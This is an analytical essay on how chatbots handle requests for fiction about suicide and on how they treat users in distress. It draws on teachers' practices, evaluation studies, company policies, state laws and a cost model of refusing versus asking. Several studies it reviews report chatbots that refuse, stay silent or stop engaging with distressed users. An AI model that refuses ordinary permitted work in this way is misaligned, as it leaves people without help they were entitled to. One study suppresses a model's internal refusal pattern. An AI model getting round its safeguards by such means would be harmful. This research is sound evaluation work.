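In *Crisis of Conscience*, Hummel (2007) asked poets how they handle such work. Kevin Prufer, a professor in Missouri, had a brooding student who described the shooting of schoolchildren with obvious relish. Prufer let a few pieces go by, then called him in and suggested other themes. The student tried them, wrote badly, and soon dropped the class. Prufer deeply regrets not suggesting counselling. The next student he had who wrote about campus violence was killing off his real classmates in his stories. Prufer spoke to him privately and learned he meant it as a prank. The student was embarrassed and wrote an apology, and his classmates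 welcomed him back.

Prufer's first student got a polite refusal and an alternative, and his teacher never found out what was behind the stories. A chatbot that refuses the adult's request and offers a poem about spring instead could make the same mistake.

Other teachers separate the text from the person. Major Jackson, who taught at the University of Vermont, told Hummel that he often receives poems about rape or incest from the victim's point of view. He keeps class discussion to the poem but nearly always checks afterwards that the student has somewhere else to talk about the trauma. Julie Schumacher, who taught at the University of Minnesota, asked a student who wrote violent poems whether he intended to harm himself or others. Asking distressed her, and his answer unnerved her, according to The Minnesota Daily's *When does creative writing become concerning*.

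Some teachers are stricter. The Daily Illini's *Student safety, creative rights clash* describes an introductory class whose syllabus ruled out stories about suicide and eating disorders. This refusal was only a default, since students who felt they needed to break the rule could discuss it with the teacher.

These teachers mostly seem to have followed custom. A Virginia Tech professor told Inside Higher Ed that the university's guide largely put in writing what staff already did informally. Nobody in these accounts measured whether students did better as a result, and the guide and Prufer's two cases are mainly about violence towards other people. Still, the teachers had good reason to talk to the student, because they would see him again the following week and could ask colleagues about him. A chatbot usually can't do either, so it has to learn what it can during the conversation.

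### Groups for people who self-harm

Support groups also need limits, but these are often about how members treat one another. Battle Scars, a British self-harm charity, tells new members of its groups that facilitators will intervene if they see a risk to the group. It avoids calling someone who no longer self-harms "clean", because the word implies that people who still do are dirty. The charity says it isn't a crisis service, but it continues to support members in crisis.

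Another British organization, LifeSIGNS, suggests that people who want to start a group first decide whether to require a "no-harm contract", in which members promise never to hurt themselves. The promise might reassure the organizers, but a member who broke it would have a reason to hide the injury from the people best placed to understand it. A chatbot that shuts down at the first mention of self-harm could also teach its users to hide it.

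People who run writing groups also plan for distress. Literature Wales' *Writing for Wellbeing* (2022) lists safeguarding participants alongside encouraging them to play with words, and recommends that a group agree on ground rules at the start. Lapidus' *Creating a safe setting for writing for wellbeing* advises facilitators to try an exercise themselves before giving it to others, so they know where it might be difficult.

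Some people who self-harm want a place for this sort of writing. According to Durham University's *Make Space*, the user-led group of that name has produced a zine of poetry, art and reflective writing by and for people who self-harm. Its contributors chose to share their work, so they can't speak for people who would rather never see such a zine.

A group has to protect everyone in the room, which can justify asking one member to leave out a detail or save a poem for later. That reason for refusing doesn't apply to an adult in a private chat, where nobody else has to hear the poem. But there is also nobody with him who could notice from his behavior that he is becoming distressed.

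### Silence

Some chatbots don't reply at all to a person in distress. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) noticed this while testing 25 models for Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and decided what a good reply to each should contain. Three language models graded the replies against those criteria.

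One model returned empty replies in 7.5% of conversations, and in the wrong ones. It did so in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted any refusal as safe would have scored all of these empty replies as safe.

Rein and colleagues gave empty replies a score of zero. That seems right, but the score is a judgement about what a person in crisis needs and doesn't show how silence affects him. An adult who gets no reply might assume that the app has crashed and try again, or he might conclude that he has finally written something too terrible to answer.

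### Sympathy without an invitation

A chatbot can also withdraw while sounding kind. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 40 mental health professionals and three trainees to play fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each of the five clients disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past self-injury, one per message. The researchers randomized the order for each client. The participants worded the disclosures themselves and then assessed 829 replies.

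The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it invited the client to continue talking in only 14% of replies. It was about a sixth as likely to do so after seven disclosures as after one. The contrast was clearest when the client disclosed past self-injury. In the first exchange, the model acknowledged the danger about 85% of the time but asked to hear more only about 5% of the time.

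Judd and colleagues argue that a chatbot can do harm not only by reinforcing a delusion or helping with a suicide attempt, but also by making someone feel dismissed or abandoned, and less willing to confide in anyone again. They base this on research about stigma. Therapists played the clients in the study, so it couldn't measure whether a distressed person would have felt dismissed.

The problem may also be less common in newer chatbots. In a September 2026 test, most chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies after a user turned down outside help. But many stopped recommending outside help, which is a different problem.

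### When the user declines the helpline

For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with a message that expressed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined. This continued until a reply contained no recommendation or the user had declined ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

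Every chatbot gave a referral in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in the first reply. They differed in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, meaning it almost always stopped at the first "no". The newer version stopped sooner than the older one in all five pairs that the researchers could compare.

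The user's level of risk made surprisingly little difference to how long chatbots persisted with the referral. They continued through only 1.26 more refusals when he intended to act than when he only wished to be dead. But they were much more likely to return to the referral during the talk of medieval history if he had expressed intent.

A chatbot with a low score may still have responded to the danger. The researchers stopped counting at the first reply that didn't recommend help, even if the next one would have. The four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after he declined help. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which recommended help most persistently, asked about his safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed.

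The chatbots that dropped the referral soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. When one user told Claude Opus 5 that he would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about his safety, so it did not abandon him. But Austin Gordon's chatbot had also told him that it wasn't leaving, and a man who has just turned down human help may take such a promise to mean that he doesn't need any.

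Repeating a phone number ten times is unlikely to help. Nepal and colleagues point to the training that teaches ordinary people to find out what is stopping a suicidal person from accepting help. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help included a question about this. The psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's log for NPR would have asked her a similar question.

The script limits what we can conclude, because real people explain their refusals, sometimes change their minds, and have an age, a history and circumstances that this user lacked. Nepal and colleagues don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, and nobody can work that out from conversations in which no real person needed help.

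### Recognizing distress and giving incomplete help

In 35.3% of the *DistressBench* conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one thing that clinicians wanted it to do about getting help. This figure is easy to misread as the share in which models recognized that someone was suicidal but failed to refer them.

The models usually did refer him. In a sample of 200 of these conversations, 94.5% included some route to human help, though in 18% the final reply offered none. If the sample is typical, models offered no route to help in about 2% of the conversations in which they recognized a crisis. More often, their advice was too general, or they left out a particular service or safety step.

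The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless replies but only 46% of the criteria for de-escalation, or helping to calm the crisis. The best model met 74.6% of the de-escalation criteria, so current technology can do better than the median.

Some models' standards for a good reply apparently differ from the clinicians'. The researchers showed the models replies of their own that had missed a criterion, each next to a reply that met it. When given the criterion, the models could usually identify the reply that met it, but without it they mostly chose the one that didn't. When the missing element was advice about where to get help, the models explicitly defended the omission in about 39% of their explanations.

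They may sometimes have been right. Longer replies scored higher, and the model with the best overall score typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. Adjusting for length would move it from first place to seventh. A reply earns checklist points for every useful sentence, but a man who hasn't slept for two weeks might read only the first three. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that their total scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

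### Declining the poem and staying

A chatbot can refuse to write a harmful text and still engage with the person who asked for it. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Risk and Refusal*. They gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. In some conditions, the models also received a label describing what the post was about, a response protocol that clinicians had helped write, or both. Another model then checked each reply for refusal and for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the disclosure, giving wrong information or agreeing uncritically.

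Most of the models rarely refused. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused most often, in 21% to 28% of cases depending on the set of posts. The people in these posts were describing their distress, and probably few of them were asking for anything dangerous.

The researchers traced some of these refusals to a pattern of activity inside the models. They had found it by comparing how models process ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of which concerned suicide. The pattern still helped predict which suicidal posts Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that refused most, would refuse to engage with. Models that have learned to refuse dangerous requests may therefore apply part of the same response to a person who only wants to be heard.

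Goel and colleagues then suppressed this pattern in the two models. They also tested models that followed the clinicians' protocol. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini on Reddit posts, about half of which the model had originally refused.

| Condition | Refused or avoided engaging | Reply had at least one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Refusal suppressed | 18.6% | 71.4% |
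| With labels and clinicians' protocol | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Labels and protocol, refusal partly restored | 10.5% | 3.7% |

When the researchers suppressed refusal, the model engaged more but made more mistakes and was less likely to mention suicide or self-harm explicitly. With the protocol, it engaged and made few mistakes. Its replies remained good even after the researchers restored some of its tendency to refuse, so the protocol must have done more than reduce its reluctance.

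Giving models only a label for what a post was about also worked badly. Four of the eight models gave significantly more problematic replies to the Reddit posts, and none gave significantly fewer. Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing, but the share of its replies with a problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. A company that detects the adult's risk and includes it in the model's input without further guidance might therefore get a worse answer.

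The protocol probably looks somewhat better in this study than it would in practice. Several of the researchers had also developed the checklist, so the protocol may have taught the models to score well on it. Both causal tests used small models, and the people who wrote the posts never saw the replies. The study also didn't test refusals to write a poem. Still, it gives companies good reason not to treat fewer refusals as success, and some evidence that a model can learn to stay in a difficult conversation and handle it well.

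To stay with the adult, the chatbot would decline to write the homecoming and then ask about the winter coat. A refusal without such a question, like those Rottenberg apparently received before ChatGPT wrote her note, protects a company's record on harmful texts but does little for the person who made the request.

### Writing a different poem

The remaining option is to write a different poem from the one he requested. Transluce found that newer models still sometimes struggle with creative writing about suicide. Adding a hopeful ending might help, and the trials of recovery stories give this some indirect support, though their readers hadn't asked for a different kind of story.

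Hopeful endings also have drawbacks. Durham University's *Encouraging writers to present an accurate view of self-harm* (2022) reports advice for writers that Make Space helped produce with people who have self-harmed. According to the advice, if every story ends in recovery, people may find it harder to talk about scars or ongoing self-harm. If a woman who still hurts herself asks for an honest poem and the last verse ends with a sunrise, she might feel she is being asked to cheer up.

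How the chatbot makes the change probably matters too. If it makes the speaker ninety years old without telling the adult, and he notices, he may feel managed and ask for less revealing things next time. The chatbot could instead tell him that it would rather not end the poem at the door, and ask whether he would try a version in which the dog starts barking. That is closer to what the Virginia Tech instructors do when they ask whether a student is willing to add a layer to his story. The adult can still say no, and the chatbot can then ask him why.

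## The rules companies and legislators have set

A chatbot's maker must let it write about such a death before it can offer the adult a version of the poem in which the dog barks. The main companies have all published relevant rules. OpenAI's depend mostly on the user's age, Anthropic's on the model's judgement, and Character.AI's on the format of the story. Several American states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, though legislators wrote them more for conversations than for stories.

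### Adults and teenagers on ChatGPT

In September 2025, Altman said that adults could have ChatGPT write a fictional story about suicide, but that OpenAI would train it not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, "even in a creative writing setting". If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

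Under this rule, ChatGPT would write the poem for the novelist but not for the teenager, provided it interprets the homecoming as a suicide. But Altman's example is a story that depicts suicide, and he doesn't say whether adults may also get one that romanticizes it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets more detailed rules. The October 2025 version forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm. Neither a user nor a business that builds on the model can override this "root" rule. The novelist can't suspend it by explaining her book, but her explanation can affect whether her poem counts as encouragement.

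The same rule covers people who haven't said they are suicidal. The model should respond supportively, with safety in mind, whenever the context "strongly suggests a credible risk" to the user's life. One of OpenAI's examples is a remark that everyone might be better off if the user went away for good, which is close to what the adult wrote about his family. Another is an ordinary shopping question from someone who has just lost his job and can't pay the rent. OpenAI counts simply answering the question as a violation.

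The permission for adults has a condition that Altman left out of his summary. An adult can get the story unless the conversation strongly suggests that the story is about him. That is a high standard, and a few hints scattered among requests for help with emails might not meet it. The model may not even receive the hints, because ChatGPT shortens very long conversations before the model processes them, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know what was removed.

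The model may also translate, summarize or correct the grammar of sensitive text that a user supplies, on the theory that the user already has it and the extra risk is small. It may not add new forbidden material, and the exception doesn't lift the rule on self-harm. A novelist could therefore have her own poem proofread, but the adult's request for a calmer draft would count as asking for new writing.

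In the other provision, which concerns illegal activity, OpenAI tells the model never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. The rule doesn't strictly apply to a poem, but it points to a difficulty with asking first. The adult has a reason to lie if he suspects that his answer will determine whether he gets the poem or a helpline.

### The 2026 revision

OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026 with a document organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want.

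In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the most basic prohibitions unchanged. Under the spec's pages on context, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. For the adult, this means the model should consider both his two weeks of messages and the fact that he asked for a poem.

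Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI about people who may later regret what they want now, such as someone about to send an angry email. The model can raise what the user may have overlooked and help him reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made. The passage wasn't written about suicide, where the rule against encouragement comes first. It would still suit the conversation about the poem's ending, where the chatbot could ask the adult what he would want his sister to find if she read the poem.

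Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A request like the adult's, which contains several hints but no explicit statement, would be a more useful example than one from a man who announces a plan.

### What changes under 18

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists self-harm and suicide among the areas where the model should "take extra care". This is milder and more sensible than Altman's wording three months earlier. Taken literally, a ban on discussing suicide would stop ChatGPT from talking about it with a suicidal fifteen-year-old, although the screening trials found no harm in asking teenagers about it directly.

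SQ Magazine reported that the limits apply even when a teenager presents a request as fictional or educational. It is less clear what they require for a homework poem in which an old woman dies in her bed, since a model could take extra care and still write it.

In August 2026, OpenAI gathered its protections into ChatGPT for Teens. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026), Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the company wanted to keep unsuitable material from teenagers without talking down to them. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the updated principles also say that the model should not enable first-person violent or sexual role-play with minors, even if it is not graphic, or suggest that it has feelings for them. That would rule out a character like the one in Sewell Setzer's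 case, which allegedly told him to come home, and no one would have to interpret what "home" meant to apply the rule.

### Guessing a user's age

All of this depends on OpenAI knowing who is under 18. According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI's software estimates a user's age from their stated age, how long the account has existed, when they are active, how they use the product and what they talk about. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version until they prove their age.

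Even good age-estimation software makes many errors when most users are adults. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software identifies 90% of them while misclassifying 5% of adults. It would place 90 minors and 45 adults in the teenage version, so a third of the people there would be adults, and it would miss ten minors. As with any such system, OpenAI could miss fewer minors by lowering the threshold for classifying a user as one, but it would then misclassify more adults.

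A novelist misclassified as a minor loses help with her poem until she verifies her age, which in some places may mean showing identification. A teenager misclassified as an adult gets the adult rule, under which the model should write the story unless it detects danger. The novelist may also be easier to misclassify than an adult who doesn't write fiction, because if she is working on the diary of a fifteen-year-old character, her topics could look like a fifteen-year-old's.

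Common Sense Media tested the system over many days, and none of its adult-registered test accounts switched to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts don't have a real teenager's habits, so the software may do better with real users, but a stated age of 13 is about as strong a clue as a conversation can contain.

### Anthropic's judgement and its banner

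Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution has no line like Altman's permitting a particular kind of story for a particular kind of user. It lists refusing to engage with fiction among the familiar ways a model can be too cautious. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone will use the result to do harm.

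Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and choose the response that would be best for the group as a whole. The people who might send the novelist's sentence on its own would include poets, students and mourners, as well as some people in danger. The adult belongs to the smaller group who send it after two weeks of messages like his, so the best response to him may be different.

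Claude should also take more care where users are likely to be vulnerable, as in a consumer app. When a life is at risk, it should give basic safety information, whatever a business customer has instructed. It can stop suggesting professional help if a user discussing his troubles asks it to and nothing indicates that he is at risk.

This approach can handle cases that nobody foresaw. It also makes failures harder to identify, because a critic who thinks Claude should have refused to write a poem usually can't point to a written rule that Claude broke.

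The help banner follows a simpler rule. Anthropic built its classifier to flag possible suicidal thoughts and also "fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm", so the novelist may see the banner too. It offers a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or resources for the user's country, through a network covering more than 170 countries. The classifier doesn't have to determine whether a poem's speaker is the user. If the banner appears for the novelist by mistake, she can ignore it, whereas a mistaken refusal would leave her without the poem. But the classifier may miss the homecoming poem because the request doesn't mention suicide.

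Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use Claude's own app, and users confirm when they sign up that they are at least 18. If a user later gives a younger age in a conversation, Anthropic reviews the account and disables it if the user is a minor. In late 2025 it was also developing a classifier to detect less obvious signs that a user is underage. Common Sense Media points out that the age check relies on what users report, and that other companies can license Claude and build it into products for younger people.

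The ban is simpler than OpenAI's version for teenagers, but a suicidal sixteen-year-old who mentions her age could lose the account she has been confiding in. Judd and colleagues' worry about people who feel dismissed after a disclosure would apply to her too.

### Guided stories on Character.AI

Character.AI has barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters since 25 November 2025, though they can still make videos and stories, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Dataconomy quotes the company as saying it offers them a format called Stories "in lieu of open-ended chat".

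Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* describes how Stories works. Users pick two or three characters and a genre, then write a premise or have the software generate one. The AI tells the story and frequently stops to let them choose what happens next. They can replay the story and make different choices.

This format removes much of what Voinea and colleagues called leaky. A character no longer answers whatever the user types, and the story has branches that the user can go back and compare. If one branch ends in a death, they know there were others. But the user can still supply the premise, so keeping suicide out of the story depends on the company's filters.

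Character.AI also promised that Stories would not reuse sensitive material from old chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025). Safety advocates were unconvinced and called the change an admission about the company's product. They may be right about the motive, but a company that finds a feature dangerous for children should presumably replace it.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users from using its models to facilitate self-harm but allows for exceptions on artistic grounds. Those exceptions could cover the novelist's poem, but the policy doesn't specify how Gemini should answer the adult.

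| Company | Adult who asks for fiction about suicide | User under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model should help, unless the context strongly suggests that he is at risk | Tighter limits, which also apply to fiction |
| Anthropic | The model weighs the creative value against the risk, and a help banner may appear | No account on Claude's own app |
| Character.AI | Open-ended chat with characters remains available | Guided stories only |

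### What the state laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT may qualify, since Austin Gordon had that sort of relationship with it. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

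Read literally, "suicide content" in California's law could include the novelist's poem and perhaps a summary of *Anna Karenina*. OpenAI's policy of helping adults with stories about suicide would then be hard to reconcile with the law. A court might well read the law more narrowly, as covering only content that could encourage the user toward suicide. Until one does, companies have a reason to refuse, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

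From July 2027, operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. These figures will be useful because nobody outside the companies has them now. But they won't show whether a chatbot asked about something the user had mentioned or only displayed a crisis line's phone number.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. Operators of AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer the user to help. The law doesn't restrict the story itself, so a chatbot could write the poem and comply by adding a referral. It also doesn't settle whether a speaker's longing for home counts as something the user has expressed.

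Washington's House Bill 2225, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires operators to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also take reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. These two categories resemble the distinction between harmful meaning and harmful information. The rule applies to fiction, because a poem can encourage self-harm, but a court would have to decide whether the homecoming does.

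In all three states, the duties concerning suicide protect adults as well as minors. Legislators in California and Washington added protections for minors, but they did not adopt OpenAI's rule, which allows such stories for adults but not for teenagers.

### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Any American law that restricts what a chatbot may write could conflict with the First Amendment. When Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, the company argued that the court should dismiss her case because its characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech.

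Conway also let product-liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Under that distinction, parents could sue because an app failed to check ages, but would have a harder time suing because a character made death sound peaceful. Because of the January 2026 settlement, no higher court will review her decision. Her decision also doesn't bind judges elsewhere, including those handling the cases against OpenAI in California.

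Older cases about art favour the companies. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. They had sued the singer and his record company. The court held that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were not directed at causing any listener's imminent suicide.

A chatbot writes the adult's poem for him alone, perhaps with two weeks of his messages available to it, whereas Osbourne recorded his songs for anyone who bought the album and knew nothing about the individual listener. This is probably the best argument for treating the poem differently from a song, but it applies much less to the novelist. A law that stopped chatbots from writing about suicide for anybody would be hard to defend because it would also restrict her. A law about what a company does once it has strong evidence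 of danger would be easier to defend.

### Adults on the wrong side of the age line

Critics of an age limit can point out that Sophie Rottenberg and Gordon were both adults when they died, so the protections for teenagers would not have covered them. The limit also restricts some young people who would benefit from writing, such as a seventeen-year-old who wants to finish a story about a friend who died.

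OpenAI responds that it instead protects adults by having its models consider context. It says it changed the Model Spec so that models would pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training for requests that look harmless until one considers what came before them. In the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%.

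OpenAI doesn't give the rate before the improvement, so the figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 6% to 9%. Peart and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rarely met their standard when the hints were scattered, which is a reason for caution, though OpenAI's scenarios may have been more explicit than theirs. The adult's protection depends entirely on the model recognizing such hints, while a younger user gets at least some protection even when it doesn't.

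### Rules on paper

A published rule describes what a company wants its model to do, and OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that "unless the company measures the actual behaviors, intentions are ultimately just words". The same article relays a claim from the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without interrupting the conversation. If that is accurate, the company was measuring but did not act on the results.

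OpenAI has partly met the demand for evidence, though only with its own tests of its own rules. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the system cards the company publishes with new models now include tests of its rules for minors, including those on self-harm.

Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play as promised, but it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought were needed. Some protections got worse after the launch. The testers' institute takes money from AI companies as well as philanthropists, though it says it controls its own findings. Its results are a better guide than the principles to how ChatGPT treats teenagers in trouble, but they don't show how often ChatGPT writes stories like the homecoming poem for them.

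### Detection and privacy

Every rule that treats vulnerable users differently requires the company to find out who is vulnerable. To protect an adult who opens a new chat every night, ChatGPT has to connect what he wrote about his family on Monday with what he asks for on Friday. OpenAI does this with "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a specially trained model writes and ChatGPT can use in later chats. The summaries could solve the problem, but they also mean keeping a record of the user's most distressed moments.

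The company replies that the notes are narrow, that it keeps them for a limited time, and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters for fiction because a note could record a character's wish to die as the novelist's own, and ChatGPT might then respond to her more cautiously the next time she asked for a scene.

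Altman concedes that safety, freedom and privacy conflict. He wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer, but he allows for automated monitoring and for human review of threats to someone's life. For teenagers, he puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. He accepts that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy, but thinks it is worth it.

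That tradeoff is easier to accept if the monitoring works. Common Sense Media opened more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Its testers used them to discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly, but no parent's account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so a parent might not be alerted when a teenager first raises these subjects.

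People may also write less openly if they know software is checking for signs of danger. If the adult expects his message to lead to a record or a phone call, he may leave out the remark about being a burden and send only the request for the poem. No rule about context can help him in that case.

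## Weighing artistic freedom against risk in a single conversation

Suppose the adult does leave in the remark about being a burden, and the chatbot has all his messages when he asks for the homecoming poem. It still can't know whether he is in danger, so the best reply depends on how likely that is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the numbers here are invented unless a source is named, but the calculation can still show which guesses change which reply is best.

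### How much a warning sign should count

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who ask for the poem, 2% are at acute risk, meaning they might attempt suicide within days. A warning sign like the adult's appears in the messages of 60% of those at risk and 3% of everyone else.

| Invented example | At acute risk | Not at acute risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 120 | 294 | 29% |
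| No warning sign | 80 | 9,506 | 0.8% |

The sign raises the probability of acute risk from 2% to 29%, but most people who show it are still not at acute risk, because so few people are to begin with.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of 2%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 2% is thirteen times that. People who ask for a gentle poem about death are probably at higher risk than people who ask for recipes, and OpenAI's figure leaves out anyone who only hints, so 2% isn't absurd. But if 0.15% were right for these requests too, the same warning sign would raise the probability to only about 3%. OpenAI could narrow the range by checking how many people who request such poems write explicitly about suicide in the following week.

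If there is a 29% chance that the adult is at acute risk, the chance that he will die is much lower, since most people at high risk live. Predictions over short periods are especially poor, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) calculate in *Suicide risk assessment* that, for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, there are about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day.

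### When refusing beats writing

Let p be the probability that the user is at acute risk. Three losses matter:

- B is the loss from refusing a writer who is not at risk.
- H is the harm of writing the piece for someone who is.
- R is the harm of refusing that person.

If the chatbot writes the poem, the expected loss is pH. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1 − p)B + pR. Refusing is therefore better when

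p > B / (B + H − R)

as long as H is greater than R. Set B at 1 and H at 20. If refusing does a person at risk no harm, the threshold is about 5%. If R is 15, the threshold is about 17%. The adult, at 29%, is above both, and someone with no warning sign, at 0.8%, is well below both.

H is the hardest of the three to guess. Suppose one death is as bad as 100,000 novelists going without a poem. If the poem raises the chance of death among people at risk by one in 5,000, H is 20, and if it raises it by one in 500, H is 200. Refusing even people with no warning sign makes sense once H exceeds R by about 119, so someone who puts H at 200 and thinks refusals do little harm has a coherent case for refusing everybody.

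If R is at least as large as H, refusing is never better than writing the poem, however likely it is that the user is in danger. That could happen if a refusal convinced him that he had nobody left to tell. Research on refusals hasn't measured R, so even the decision about the adult depends on a guess. If there is a 29% chance that he is in danger, refusing is better than writing the poem only if R is below about 17.5.

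### Why asking first often does better

Asking a question first does less harm than either mistake the chatbot could make, which are writing the poem for someone at risk (the serious one) and refusing it to anyone else. Suppose asking causes the novelist a loss of 0.2, for the delay, and a person at risk a loss of 5, including the effects of whatever the chatbot does after the answer. With R at 15, the expected losses are as follows.

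| Reply | No warning sign in a long history (0.8%) | No history to check (2%) | Warning sign (29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.17 | 0.40 | 5.8 |
| Refuse | 1.12 | 1.28 | 5.1 |
| Ask first | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.6 |

The middle column is for someone who has just opened a new chat, like the novelist. Her chat has no earlier messages where a warning sign could have appeared, so the lack of one means little and her probability stays near 2%.

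For the adult, asking is far better than either alternative, but only because the values in the table are based on the assumption that refusing would hurt him. If R were zero, refusing him would result in a loss of about 0.7 and would be better than asking. Asking is better than refusing only when R is above about 3.

Doctors face the same choice when a patient's diagnosis is uncertain. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which the threshold for treating has the same form as the one for refusing. When a test is available, there are two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and acts on the result between them.

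The chatbot can test for risk by asking directly about suicide, but this test isn't very accurate. According to Teismann and colleagues, about 50% to 60% of suicidal people don't tell others that they are suicidal. If 45% of people at risk and 2% of everyone else would answer yes, then with R at 15, the answer could change the chatbot's decision when the probability of risk before it asks is between about 0.9% and 26%. The adult is just above that range, at 29%. If he answers no, his probability falls to about 19%, still above the 17% threshold for refusing.

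So the chatbot shouldn't write him the homecoming poem just because he denies being suicidal. It should still ask him, because a question about suicide, unlike a laboratory test, may help by itself. Teismann and colleagues report that many suicidal patients want someone to talk with them in detail about their thoughts.

### Freedom to write

Some people would object to the whole calculation because it puts a company's guess about a man's welfare above his own choice of what to write. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should respond to conduct that harms nobody else only with advice, instruction, persuasion or avoidance. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that the life a person risks "belongs to him and to no one else" (quoted in Arneson, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*).

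This position is most persuasive when applied to the 294 people in the example who show a warning sign but aren't at acute risk. Some of them are grieving or ill, or have been suicidal in the past, and they may have more reason than the novelist to write about death. A chatbot that refused them would be doing so because they had been honest about their lives.

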